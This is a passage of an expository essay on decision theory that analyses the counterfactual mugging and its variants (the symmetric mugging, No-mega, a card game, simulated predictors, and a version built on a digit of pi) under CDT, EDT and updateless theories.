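One objection is that it is unreasonable to act on probabilities one no longer holds. Meacham replies that this objection is hard to make without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected payoff by one's current probabilities, the objector has assumed the standard theory. Meacham thinks a decision rule is justified by giving intuitively correct verdicts. This reply is fair in Eve's case, where hardly anyone thinks she should keep eating until she is expelled from the Garden. It is much less help in the mugging, where many people find it absurd to hand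 over the money.

He also has to say which probabilities count as initial. The probabilities the agent happened to start life with seem arbitrary, so he prefers those it ought to have with no evidence. These would make a meeting with Omega extremely unlikely, but paying would still be the better strategy. If the probability of the game is one in a trillion, the strategy of paying is worth a trillionth of $4,950, which is still more than nothing. The verdict could change if a predictor who rewards refusal were just as likely.

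Meacham admits that the rule has awkward results in other cases. In one, an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, although she will probably drink once there.

People often defend updating by arguing that a rational agent would plan to condition its beliefs on whatever evidence it receives. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) points out that such arguments also need the principle that a rational agent carries out this plan after learning the evidence. Anyone who relies on this principle but refuses to pay Omega the $100 must explain why an earlier plan should govern their beliefs but not their payments. They can answer that the accuracy of their beliefs after tails doesn't depend on what they would have believed after heads. The expected accuracy of a plan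 for beliefs is therefore a sum with a separate term for each outcome, as in the raincoat example, so the plan to update still looks best once they know the coin landed tails, while the plan to pay does not. But they are judging both plans by their updated probabilities, and a defender of paying would judge them by the prior.

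## Three variants that test the case for paying

People who refuse to pay Omega usually argue that because the coin landed tails, what would have happened on heads no longer matters. Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, independently devised a version of the mugging in which agents who reason this way end up poorer whichever way the coin lands.

### The symmetric mugging

In this version, also known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Its predictions are always right.

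| Policy | Payoff after heads | Payoff after tails | Expected payoff before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the two players are the agent as it would be after heads and the agent as it would be after tails. Refusing saves the agent $100, whatever it would have done on the other result. But an agent that always pays gets $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

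An agent that has seen tails would do best with a policy of paying only on heads. It can't arrive at this policy by reasoning that heads didn't happen, because after heads it would likewise have reasoned that tails didn't happen and refused to pay. It would need a reason to treat the two results differently, and the problem doesn't provide one.

In this variant, someone who always pays ends up $9,900 better off than someone who always refuses, whichever way the coin lands and however biased it is. So, unlike in the original mugging, the case for paying doesn't require averaging over the two results. The variant therefore tests the principle behind refusing, which is that an agent should ignore possibilities its evidence has ruled out.

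### Paying there and refusing here

In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong takes the result to suggest that focusing only on the outcome that occurred is a mistake. If the symmetric case shows that we should judge whole policies, it seems arbitrary to go back to judging single acts in the original problem, where the better policy is to pay.

But an agent can pay in the symmetric mugging without judging policies. Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on Leong's post that an EDT agent can also get $9,900 if it thinks its choices on the two results are correlated closely enough. Suppose it has seen tails and assigns probability c to having made the same choice on heads. Paying is worth 10,000c − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − c) dollars, so the agent pays if c is above 0.505.

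This agent has updated on tails and gives heads no probability. It pays because its choice is evidence about a prediction that determines what it receives now, as in Newcomb's problem. In the original mugging it has no such reason, so it keeps its $100. This position is consistent. Demski expected people who hold it to say that paying in the symmetric case is better even given how the coin landed, and the case has not persuaded them to care about the other outcome.

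Making the two results less alike, for instance by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, is a possible repair, but it does little to stop the agent from assuming it would do the same on both. Both sums are small next to $10,000, and someone willing to pay $100 for this reason would almost certainly pay $200. An EDT agent that did think its two choices unrelated, with c = 1/2, would value refusing at $5,000 and paying at $4,900. It would refuse on either result for the same reason, and so get nothing.

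*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the symmetric mugging "all-upside" and the original, where only other possible selves gain, "mixed-upside". It argues that one can build a decision theory that does well in all-upside problems without paying in mixed-upside ones, but that no natural theory is likely to do the reverse. So the symmetric mugging is a good argument against CDT for anyone who thinks the richer agent chose better, but it only weakly supports paying in the original.

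Leong later raised the stakes in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything, including the result of the toss, and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1,000,000 in damage to the agent. Always paying therefore costs the agent $1, compared with $1,000,000 for always refusing.

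According to Scott Garrabrant, every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that after making an observation, one stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. Leong targets this assumption. One reader accepted it and refused to hand over the dollar, reasoning that his other self didn't exist to be punished. Another replied that Omega would have predicted this refusal and would punish the first reader himself. The reply is correct, but it appeals only to what happens in the actual world. An EDT agent could ignore every other world and still pay the dollar to avoid the damage in this one.

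A CDT agent refuses because the envelope is already sealed. One commenter asked why this should persuade defenders of CDT, who already know that they lose to Omega in other problems. It probably gives them no new reason to change their minds, except that the loss is larger. Another commenter pointed out that the refined version replaces an offer with a threat, and giving in to threats may invite more of them. Leong rules this out by stipulating that nobody will find out and that nothing like it will happen again.

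### No-mega, who rewards refusal

The argument for paying in the original problem averages over possible outcomes, so it depends on which outcomes are included. Caspian, a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging*, invented a second predictor, No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega predicts whether the agent would have paid if Omega had asked for $100. Without offering the agent any choice, it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have refused and nothing to one that would have paid.

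Caspian then imagined a magic box with a probability written on it. Call this probability r. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability r. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the original game. Before opening the box, an agent with a policy of paying Omega expects 4,950(1 − r) dollars, and one with a policy of refusing expects 10,000r. Paying is the better policy only if

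r < 4,950/14,950 ≈ 0.33.

If the two predictors are equally likely, the payer expects $2,475 and the refuser $5,000.

Suppose Omega appears and asks for the money. One commenter argued that No-mega no longer matters, because Omega is now known to exist and No-mega is still very unlikely to. An agent that updates on what it observes can argue this way, but it can also argue that heads no longer matters, which leaves it no reason to pay. If an agent chooses a policy instead, its instruction for tails determines both what it would have received from No-mega and what it would have received on heads. Another reader had assumed that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists, but dropped the assumption after realizing that a being that predicts the response can make it matter in other worlds too.

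A participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* turned this into a dilemma for updateless decision theory (UDT), a policy-level theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. If the agent updates on Omega's presence, it needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. If it updates on neither, it should follow whatever policy was best by its original prior, which may give No-mega a substantial probability.

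A defender of paying could choose an intermediate prior that treats the rules of Omega's game as known and the result of the coin toss as unknown. But Nesov's agent was never in that state of knowledge, because it learned the rules and the result together. The defender has to explain why the agent should choose its policy from this hypothetical state rather than from an earlier one. This is harder to explain when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

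Another participant in the thread replied that thought experiments exist to test particular features of decision theories. Omega is trustworthy in the story so that we can set other possibilities aside, and if anti-muggers turned out to be common, we should just change the story. This seems right about the thought experiment. If the prior contains only Omega and a fair coin, a policy-level theory recommends paying. But the reply doesn't help someone who actually meets Omega and has to decide which prior to use.

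One way to defend paying under a broader prior is to add a third predictor, which rewards people who would pay Omega. If No-mega and the third predictor are equally likely, they cancel out and paying is the better policy again. Paying remains better as long as the probability of No-mega exceeds that of the third predictor by less than 0.495 times the probability of Omega. This margin is very small when Omega is unlikely. If the prior probability of meeting Omega is one in a trillion, an excess of half a trillionth is enough to make refusing the better policy.

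One might also argue that No-mega is less likely than Omega. A participant in the thread suggested that a real agent would use something like the universal prior, which halves a world's weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that generates it. A world with No-mega plausibly needs a longer program, because No-mega's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in Omega's game. With one extra bit, No-mega would be half as likely as Omega, so r would be 1/3 and refusing would still be slightly better, at $3,333 against $3,300. With two extra bits, r would be 1/5 and paying would be clearly better, at $3,960 against $2,000.

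This argument is reasonable, but nobody has done the calculation for a realistic prior, which would contain many other odd predictors. A sceptic in the same thread doubted that UDT is useful because we know too little about what policy it would choose for a given prior.

No-mega's offer must also specify whether the agent knows about No-mega when it responds to Omega. In reply to Caspian, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get No-mega's money only if it asked what he would do knowing about it, but Caspian's No-mega asks what the agent would do without having met it. An agent can have different instructions for the two cases only if it can tell them apart.

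The difficulty affects policy-level theories much more than CDT or EDT, and it also arises outside mixed-upside problems. Suppose the box contains both No-mega and the Omega of the symmetric mugging, and No-mega rewards those who would refuse on both results. A consistent payer then expects 9,900(1 − r) and a consistent refuser expects 10,000r, so refusing is the better of the two policies if r is above about 0.497. An EDT agent that has met Omega and is confident that it would make the same choice on both results pays regardless of r.

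### A card game without a supernatural predictor

Some people refuse to pay because they doubt that Omega is telling the truth, or that anything could predict people so well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a game that two ordinary people could play and presents it as equivalent to the mugging. Garrabrant had posed it a year earlier as a kind of poker.

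Alice receives a card at random, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he believes with probability b that the card is high, his expected loss is

(1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p = b, so he does best to state his real belief. Alice wants him to think the card is low.

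Alice and Bob play only once. Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in another room and can't see her face. Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, her best possible result. If she hides it and Bob knows that she never shows her cards, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
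|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If Alice shows only her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. Any policy that lets him tell the cards apart moves his answer to 0 half the time and to 1 the other half. Because her loss grows with the square of his answer, she loses more when he answers 1 than she gains when he answers 0.

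Randomising doesn't help her either. If she shows a low card with probability s, Bob assigns probability 1/(2 − s) to a hidden card being high, and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)). The loss increases with s, from 1/4 when she never shows a low card to 1/2 when she always does.

Hiding a low card corresponds to paying Omega. It costs Alice 25 cents, but being someone who would do it saves her 75 cents when her card is high. So before the deal, she would like Bob to see her commit to hiding her card, whether it is high or low. A policy-level agent hides it without a commitment. But if Alice treats Bob's answer to a hidden card as fixed, as CDT requires, she should show a low card, because showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs her p² dollars for any positive p.

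Alice also knows the rules before the game starts, unlike Nesov's agent. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and they warn that a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities. An earlier self could easily foresee Alice's game but not a visit from Omega.

### Reputation, repetition and Bob's skill

Demski expected fewer people to object to the card game than to Omega, since good poker players have to reason this way. Poker players hide good and bad hands alike, but they usually play many hands against the same people. If Alice shows a low card today and Bob concludes that she always shows them, she saves 25 cents now, but her average loss in each later round rises from 25 cents to 50. After one more round she has lost what she gained, and after two she is worse off. A CDT agent would stay silent for this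 reason alone, without considering what would have happened if today's card had been high.

The same is true of people who refuse to confirm or deny anything, even when they have nothing to hide. They generally expect to face more questions, and they want their silence to reveal nothing when they do have a secret. Reputation and repetition explain their behaviour as well as a policy-level theory does, so our intuition that it is sensible is little evidence for paying in a one-off case.

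Demski and Garrabrant exclude these explanations by having Alice play only once, but then Bob has no earlier rounds to learn her policy from. Leong replied to Demski that in a single game there is no real reason to hide a low card unless the other player is a pretty powerful predictor. How powerful depends on what Bob assumes when he can't work out Alice's policy. Suppose he works it out with probability a and otherwise treats her like anyone else. If he thinks a card hidden by a typical player is as likely to be high as low, hiding a low card is the better policy for Alice when a is above 1/3. If he assumes that a typical player shows low cards, so that a hidden card must be high, a has to be above 2/3.

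A close friend might meet these requirements, which are modest compared with what Omega can do, but a stranger in another room probably wouldn't. If Bob can't tell anything about Alice in particular, her policy doesn't affect what he infers from a hidden card, so she should show a low card even under a policy-level theory.

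## The mugging when the predictor simulates the agent

Before awarding the $10,000, Omega has to find out what the agent would do on tails. One way is to make a copy of the agent, tell it that the coin landed tails, ask it for $100 and see whether it pays. Several readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that an agent facing Omega might be this copy. That possibility gives even a CDT agent a reason to pay.

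Suppose Omega copies the agent only if the coin lands heads. The copy has all the agent's memories and hears the same request in the same words.

```
Omega tosses a fair coin
├── heads (1/2): Omega asks the copy for $100
│     ├── copy pays: the real agent gets $10,000
│     └── copy refuses: the real agent gets $0
└── tails (1/2): Omega asks the real agent for $100
      ├── agent pays: the real agent loses $100
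      └── agent refuses: the real agent loses $0
```

The agent would hear the request on either result, so hearing it doesn't rule out heads. It gives probability 1/2 to being the copy and 1/2 to being the real agent. If it is the copy, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If it is the real agent, paying costs $100. For a CDT agent, paying is therefore worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

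the same as before the toss, and refusing is worth nothing. An EDT agent pays for the same reason.

### One path or two

The two decision points in this tree lie in one information set, but no path passes through both. The agent has made no earlier choice at either point, so its experience is the same at both. The problem therefore has perfect recall in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, and, as expected, planning and acting give the same answer. Halfers and thirders also agree, since each path has only one decision point. The agent's uncertainty about who it is is just uncertainty about how the coin landed.

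Newcomb's problem looks different when the predictor simulates the agent.

```
The copy chooses
├── one box: the predictor fills the opaque box
│     └── the real agent chooses
│           ├── one box: $1,000,000
│           └── both boxes: $1,001,000
└── both boxes: the predictor leaves the opaque box empty
      └── the real agent chooses
            ├── one box: $0
            └── both boxes: $1,000
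```

Here every path passes through the copy's choice and then the real agent's, so the agent is absentminded, like the driver. Cooper and colleagues work out what a CDT agent should do if it gives probability 1/2 to being the copy. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the real agent, so the expected gain is $499,500. This is half of the $999,000 advantage that one-boxing has when evaluated in advance, because the agent spreads that advantage over two decisions.

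The simulated Newcomb problem is still easier than the absent-minded driver's. An agent that takes one box with probability q expects 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars, which is linear in q, so randomising doesn't help.

| Problem | Decision points on a path | Perfect recall? | Does the value of one choice depend on the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mugging | One | Yes | No |
| Simulated Newcomb | Two | No | No |
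| Absent-minded driver | One or two | No | Yes |

One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined Omega running a copy of the agent before tossing the coin. The mugging then no longer has perfect recall. The copy makes a decision in every game and the real agent in half of them, so a thirder assigns probability 2/3 to being the copy. The copy's payment has an even chance of earning $10,000, which makes paying worth 2/3 × $5,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300. A CDT halfer assigns probability 3/4 to being the copy and also pays, but would pay up to $15,000, even though the game is worth playing only if Omega asks for less than $10,000.

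Simulation also changes what CDT recommends in the variants. In the symmetric mugging, an agent that hears "tails" may be the real agent after tails or a copy that Omega is running after heads. Paying is again worth $4,950, and the same holds if it hears "heads". A CDT agent therefore pays whichever result it hears and ends up with $9,900, although it would refuse to pay if Omega made its prediction without running copies.

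No-mega is harder to dismiss if it predicts by running a copy of the agent that meets Omega, because an agent that sees Omega may be that copy and so can't conclude that No-mega is absent. If the real agent is equally likely to meet either predictor, an agent that sees Omega gives probability 1/2 to being No-mega's copy, 1/4 to being Omega's copy and 1/4 to being real. Paying is then worth 1/4 × $10,000 − 1/4 × $100 − 1/2 × $10,000 = −$2,525, so the agent refuses, as the best policy requires.

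### Two copies and a bad bargain

A less generous Omega shows how the argument can go wrong. It asks for $101 on tails. On heads it runs two copies, picks one at random and gives the real agent $100 if that copy paid. The game isn't worth playing, since a payer loses 50 cents on average:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50.

A thirder who hears the request thinks it equally likely to be the first copy, the second copy or the real agent. It might reason that copies who pay earn $100, so paying is worth

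2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

If it pays for this reason every time it meets this Omega, it will steadily lose money.

The mistake is to credit each copy with the whole $100. Omega consults only one of the two, so a copy that pays raises the probability of the prize by 1/2, which is worth $50. The correct sum is

2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ −$0.33,

and the agent refuses. A reader of *SUDT*, a LessWrong post about a simple updateless theory, made a similar point about another of Yudkowsky's puzzles. Someone who is only 1/1000 responsible for a decision shouldn't reason as if they made it alone.

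CDT divides the influence this way automatically because it holds the other copy's choice fixed. An EDT thirder calculates the $33 through the same double counting that Briggs found in bets with Sleeping Beauty.

The number of copies doesn't change a CDT thirder's choice in the original mugging. If Omega ran 99 copies on heads and consulted one at random, the thirder would be 99% sure of being a copy, but each copy would control only 1/99 of the prize. Paying would be worth $99, which is less than the $4,950 it is worth with one copy but still better than refusing. A CDT halfer assigns a probability of 1/2 to being one of the copies, however many there are, and so refuses to pay once Omega runs more than 100.

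A copy's influence also depends on how Omega uses its answer. Suppose Omega pays the $100 only if both copies hand over their $101. An agent that expects to pay then thinks that a refusal by either copy would lose the whole prize, so CDT does value paying at $33. The agent therefore keeps paying, although a policy of refusing has a higher expected value in advance. An agent that expects to refuse also keeps refusing, because one copy can't earn the prize alone. So CDT with thirding can permit a bad policy here, as it can for the driver.

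### Predictors that are not exact copies

Some predictors are less accurate than an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent facing one can still reach the best policy by adjusting its beliefs about where it is. They use "dependant" for any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If the agent performs an act with probability p, the dependant performs the corresponding act with probability F(p), where F is the dependence function. For an exact copy, F(p) = p.

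One of their examples is a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy, for which

F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

where p is the probability that the agent takes one box and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000.

They turn this into a problem with copies by supposing that the predictor tosses its own coin. After heads, it fills the box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the copy takes one box. This gives the right accuracy, since a one-boxer finds the box full half the time after heads and always after tails. Counting the copy's decision, the agent now decides once after heads and twice after tails, which is the same number of times that Beauty wakes.

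A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the copy, so the expected gain from taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. A halfer gives probability 1/4 to being the copy, but still expects to gain $249,250 by taking one box. They would disagree if the transparent box held $400,000. Judged in advance, taking one box would still be better, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000, and the thirder would take one. The halfer would take both, because taking one box would bring an expected gain of $250,000 from the chance of being the copy and an expected loss of $300,000 from the chance of being the real agent.

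The same device works for an imperfect Omega. If Omega is right with probability r, we can suppose that on heads it runs a copy of the agent with probability 2r − 1 and otherwise awards the prize at random. A CDT agent then pays when (2r − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, which means r is above 0.505. Paying becomes the better policy before the toss at the same threshold.

### What simulations can reproduce

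Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependant's behaviour can come from a fixed number of simulations exactly when F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. Their example of a function that fails this condition is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which describes a dependant that always acts if the agent randomises evenly and never acts if the agent is fully predictable. No fixed number of simulations can produce this behaviour, because an agent that randomises evenly will sometimes do the same thing in every simulation, and then the dependant can't distinguish it from a predictable one.

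A more elaborate example concerns twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and decides on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. When Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

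F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each awakening, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder gives probability 6/7 to being simulated.

Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. At that policy, she gains 1/3 by cooperating if she is in a simulation and loses 2 if she is not. Since 6/7 × 1/3 = 1/7 × 2, she is indifferent, and CDT permits this policy. But CDT also permits her to always defect, which is worth about 2.08, or to cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy and is worth about 1.68.

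### Beliefs without simulations

Many dependence functions have no exact simulation model. Cooper and colleagues show that enough simulations can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They also offer a direct method that works whenever F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. They call this method generalised generalised thirding, since generalised thirding is their name for counting visits.

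The method describes how the dependant responds to a small change in the agent's policy. If the agent moves from p a small fraction ε of the way to another policy p′, then

F(p + ε(p′ − p)) ≈ F(p) + ερ[τ(p′) − F(p)].

Here τ assigns each act a target, which is the behaviour the dependant shifts towards when the agent performs that act more often. The average target under p′ is τ(p′), and the weight ρ is the speed of the shift. The agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each of the dependant's decision points by ρ and divides its confidence in proportion to the results. It also assumes that if it is the dependant, performing an act makes the dependant behave according to that act's target.

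For the 75%-accurate predictor, we can set ρ = 1, with targets of 0.75 for taking one box and 0.25 for taking both. The agent then gives probability 1/2 to being the predictor's decision, and believes that in this position taking one box raises the chance of a full box by 0.5. Its expected gain is

1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500.

An agent that expects to take one box could instead use ρ = 2, give probability 2/3 to being the predictor's decision, and credit itself with raising the chance of a full box by only 0.25. It would still take one box. CDT allows the same policies for every permitted choice of weights, because a higher probability of being the dependant comes with a smaller influence. This is convenient, but it makes the probabilities look less like beliefs about where one is. The agent could be almost certain that it was part of the predictor, or much less confident, and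 the problem gives no way to tell which is right.

Their main theorem is that CDT combined with these beliefs allows a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would, to first order, increase the ex ante expected payoff. No shift from an ex ante optimal policy can increase that payoff, so these policies are always allowed. Dorothea's other two policies show that others can be allowed too.

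This extends Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3, which covers exact repetitions of the same choice. In 2016, Jessica Taylor obtained a related result for "memoryless Cartesian environments", in which an agent makes an observation, acts on it and forgets it before the next one. She showed that CDT allows a thirder to follow any policy that a policy-level theory would choose, for the same reason that the driver's best plan is action-optimal. Newcomb's problem and the mugging fit this setting if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues don't need the copy if the dependence is smooth enough.

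### When no belief about one's place will help

Cooper and colleagues prove an impossibility result for some problems in which the predictor responds abruptly to the agent's policy, so that the dependence function is discontinuous. In these problems, CDT rejects the only ex ante optimal policy under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent must give some probability to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. Second, the agent must give no probability to being somewhere that its policy never leads.

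Such a case is easy to build. A predictor answers yes twice if the agent's policy is to go left with probability exactly 1/2, and no twice otherwise. The agent gets $1,000 if at least one answer is yes, and $1 more if it goes left. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected $1,000.50.

Suppose a CDT agent with this policy wonders where it is. If it is in one of the predictor's simulations, changing its answer to no would do no harm, because the other answer would still be yes. If it is the real agent, going left gains it $1. It therefore prefers to go left for certain, and an agent with that policy gets $1. The agent would see a reason to keep answering yes only if it thought the other answer might be no, which never happens under the best policy.

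Cooper and colleagues also assume that dependants randomise independently each time they act, and show that their results depend on this assumption. Neither limit matters if Omega runs one faithful copy, and the objections to using the simulation argument in the mugging concern other issues.

### Objections to the copy

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* complained that Omega would be creating and murdering copies of people if it simulated them. Another replied that Omega could work out the decision without a straightforward simulation, perhaps just by checking which decision theory the agent follows. A CDT agent that knows Omega works this way knows that it isn't a copy, so it refuses to pay.

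A CDT agent would refuse to pay only if it were very sure that Omega doesn't run a copy of it. Suppose the agent thinks that on heads Omega runs a copy with probability s and otherwise predicts in some other way. The agent pays if s × $10,000 is more than $100, so a suspicion of just over 1% is enough. But Nesov could add that Omega never runs copies. This would not change the payoffs of the two policies before the toss, and someone who thinks those payoffs are the reason to pay will find it odd that a CDT agent's answer depends on Omega's method.

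Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even without a simulation. Perhaps it only matters that something behaves exactly as the agent does. It is easier to accept that the agent could identify with a detailed model of its reasoning than with a note in Omega's records that it follows CDT, because the note doesn't hear a request or consider whether to pay.

For a CDT agent to have a reason to pay, the copy's choice must also control the prize. Suppose Omega runs no copies, but on heads a friend of the agent runs one that hears the same request, and the friend has no influence on Omega. The agent again gives probability 1/2 to being a copy. Paying is worth −$50 to a CDT agent, because the friend's copy can't cause Omega to do anything. It is worth $4,950 to an EDT agent, because the copy's payment is excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment. An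 EDT agent has a reason to pay as long as it is unsure how the coin landed.

The copy also needs a reason to care about the real agent's money, since the $10,000 goes to someone else and Omega may switch the copy off as soon as it has answered. An agent that cares only about what happens to the individual now making the decision has no reason to pay if it is the copy. The usual answer is that the copy should count the real agent's gain as its own, because it has the agent's memories and aims and separated from it only moments ago. A little concern is enough, since a CDT agent pays if, as the copy, it would value a dollar for the real agent at more than a cent. If the agent wants the money for a charity, its copy wants the charity to have it too.

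What Omega tells the agent is a harder obstacle. Nesov's Omega is honest, and Nesov adds in *Counterfactual Mugging* that "in all reality" it only asks for the $100. An agent that takes this at face value assigns probability zero to being a copy that Omega runs after heads.

A defender of the simulation argument can reply that the copy would hear the same assurance and find it just as convincing. Omega is trying to predict what the agent would do if an honest being said the coin had landed tails, and a copy that doubted this might choose differently. So the assurance can't help the agent work out whether it is the original or the copy. But in that case Omega tells the copy something false. If Omega is honest with copies too, it can't run this simulation after heads and must make its prediction another way.

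## The mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact

An agent who pays Omega after tails can say that the coin might have landed heads. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so the agent can no longer say this. Omega says it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit.

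In this version, an even 10,000th digit of pi replaces tails and an odd one replaces heads. Unlike a coin that landed tails but could have landed heads, an even digit of pi could not have been odd. Someone who pays therefore gives up $100 for the sake of a case that is logically impossible.

### Being unsure about mathematics

Someone is logically uncertain when the answer to a question follows from what they already know, but they haven't worked it out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the idea with the 10^100th digit of pi. Anyone with a formula for pi has all the information they need to find the digit, but they can't finish the calculation. It seems reasonable for them to treat even and odd as equally likely and bet accordingly.

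Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that met its standards would know every digit. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* explains that someone who is unsure what follows from their beliefs has to put some probability on inconsistent possibilities. One such possibility is that pi has its usual definition and an odd 10,000th digit.

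### Before and after the calculation

Before anyone has computed the digit, the agent gives each parity probability 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If Omega hasn't made its prediction either, CDT and EDT agents would both commit to paying.

Now suppose Omega has computed the digit but hasn't announced it. The agent's probabilities stay the same unless it suspects Omega of choosing this digit because it is even. One of Nesov's readers raised this worry, since an Omega that knew the digit beforehand could reliably take people's money. Another replied that, as in the original problem, Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the result. In fact the agent can tolerate a good deal of suspicion. If it gives probability z to Omega having deliberately picked an even digit, and otherwise thinks the parities equally likely, paying is worth

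0.5(1 − z) × $10,000 − 0.5(1 + z) × $100 = 4,950 − 5,050z dollars,

which is positive unless z is above about 0.98.

Finally, Omega announces the digit and the agent checks it. The agent now has a proof that the digit is even, so, by its current probabilities, paying is worth −$100. To justify paying, it must keep using a probability of 1/2 for the statement that the digit is odd, which it can prove false, and work out what Omega would do if that statement were true.

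That second task is harder than it looks because, if the digit is odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if it were even, even though that is impossible. A participant in a later discussion remarked that the challenge of solving the problem had begun to look much like the challenge of stating it.

### How Omega could make its prediction

Nesov illustrates this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Suppose the agent's policy is to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If Omega ran the agent's program unchanged, the program would find an odd digit and pay. The agent would then collect $10,000, and would also have kept its $100 if the digit had been even. To prevent this, Nesov's Omega replaces the program's test for whether the digit is odd with the answer "false". The edited program does not pay, so Omega withholds the prize.

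This edit is easy if the program works out the digit in just one place. A reader asked how Omega would edit a program to make 1 even, since almost everything a program does involves that fact. The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if a digit of pi were different, because the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. The reply was that the two cases differ only in degree. Very little else the agent knows depends on the 10,000th digit, so its influence is easier to trace.

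Omega could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. How the agent would respond is an objective fact, but an agent that can check the digit would discover the lie.

The agent has another reason to pay if Omega runs a copy of it that has been edited to calculate "even". When the agent's calculation comes out "even", either the digit is even or the agent is the edited copy. The agent can believe that mathematics couldn't have been otherwise and still not know which is true. This is the simulation argument again, and it works only if Omega runs an edited copy.

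Omega might also try to prove what the agent would do. But in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have proofs. One suggestion is to trust the shorter proof. A proof that uses only the agent's program may be shorter than one that exploits the contradiction, which must include a calculation of the digit.

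A critic asked what happens if the digit's parity has a very short proof, so that the agent loses the prize through no fault of its own. One answer is that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were a fact as plain as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the result in advance and had no reason to commit to paying.

These are suggestions rather than an agreed theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different. Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open.

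### Writing a program that will know the answer

The best argument for paying after the calculation comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), he imagines an AI that has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to, and the AI will get the program's winnings and bear its losses.

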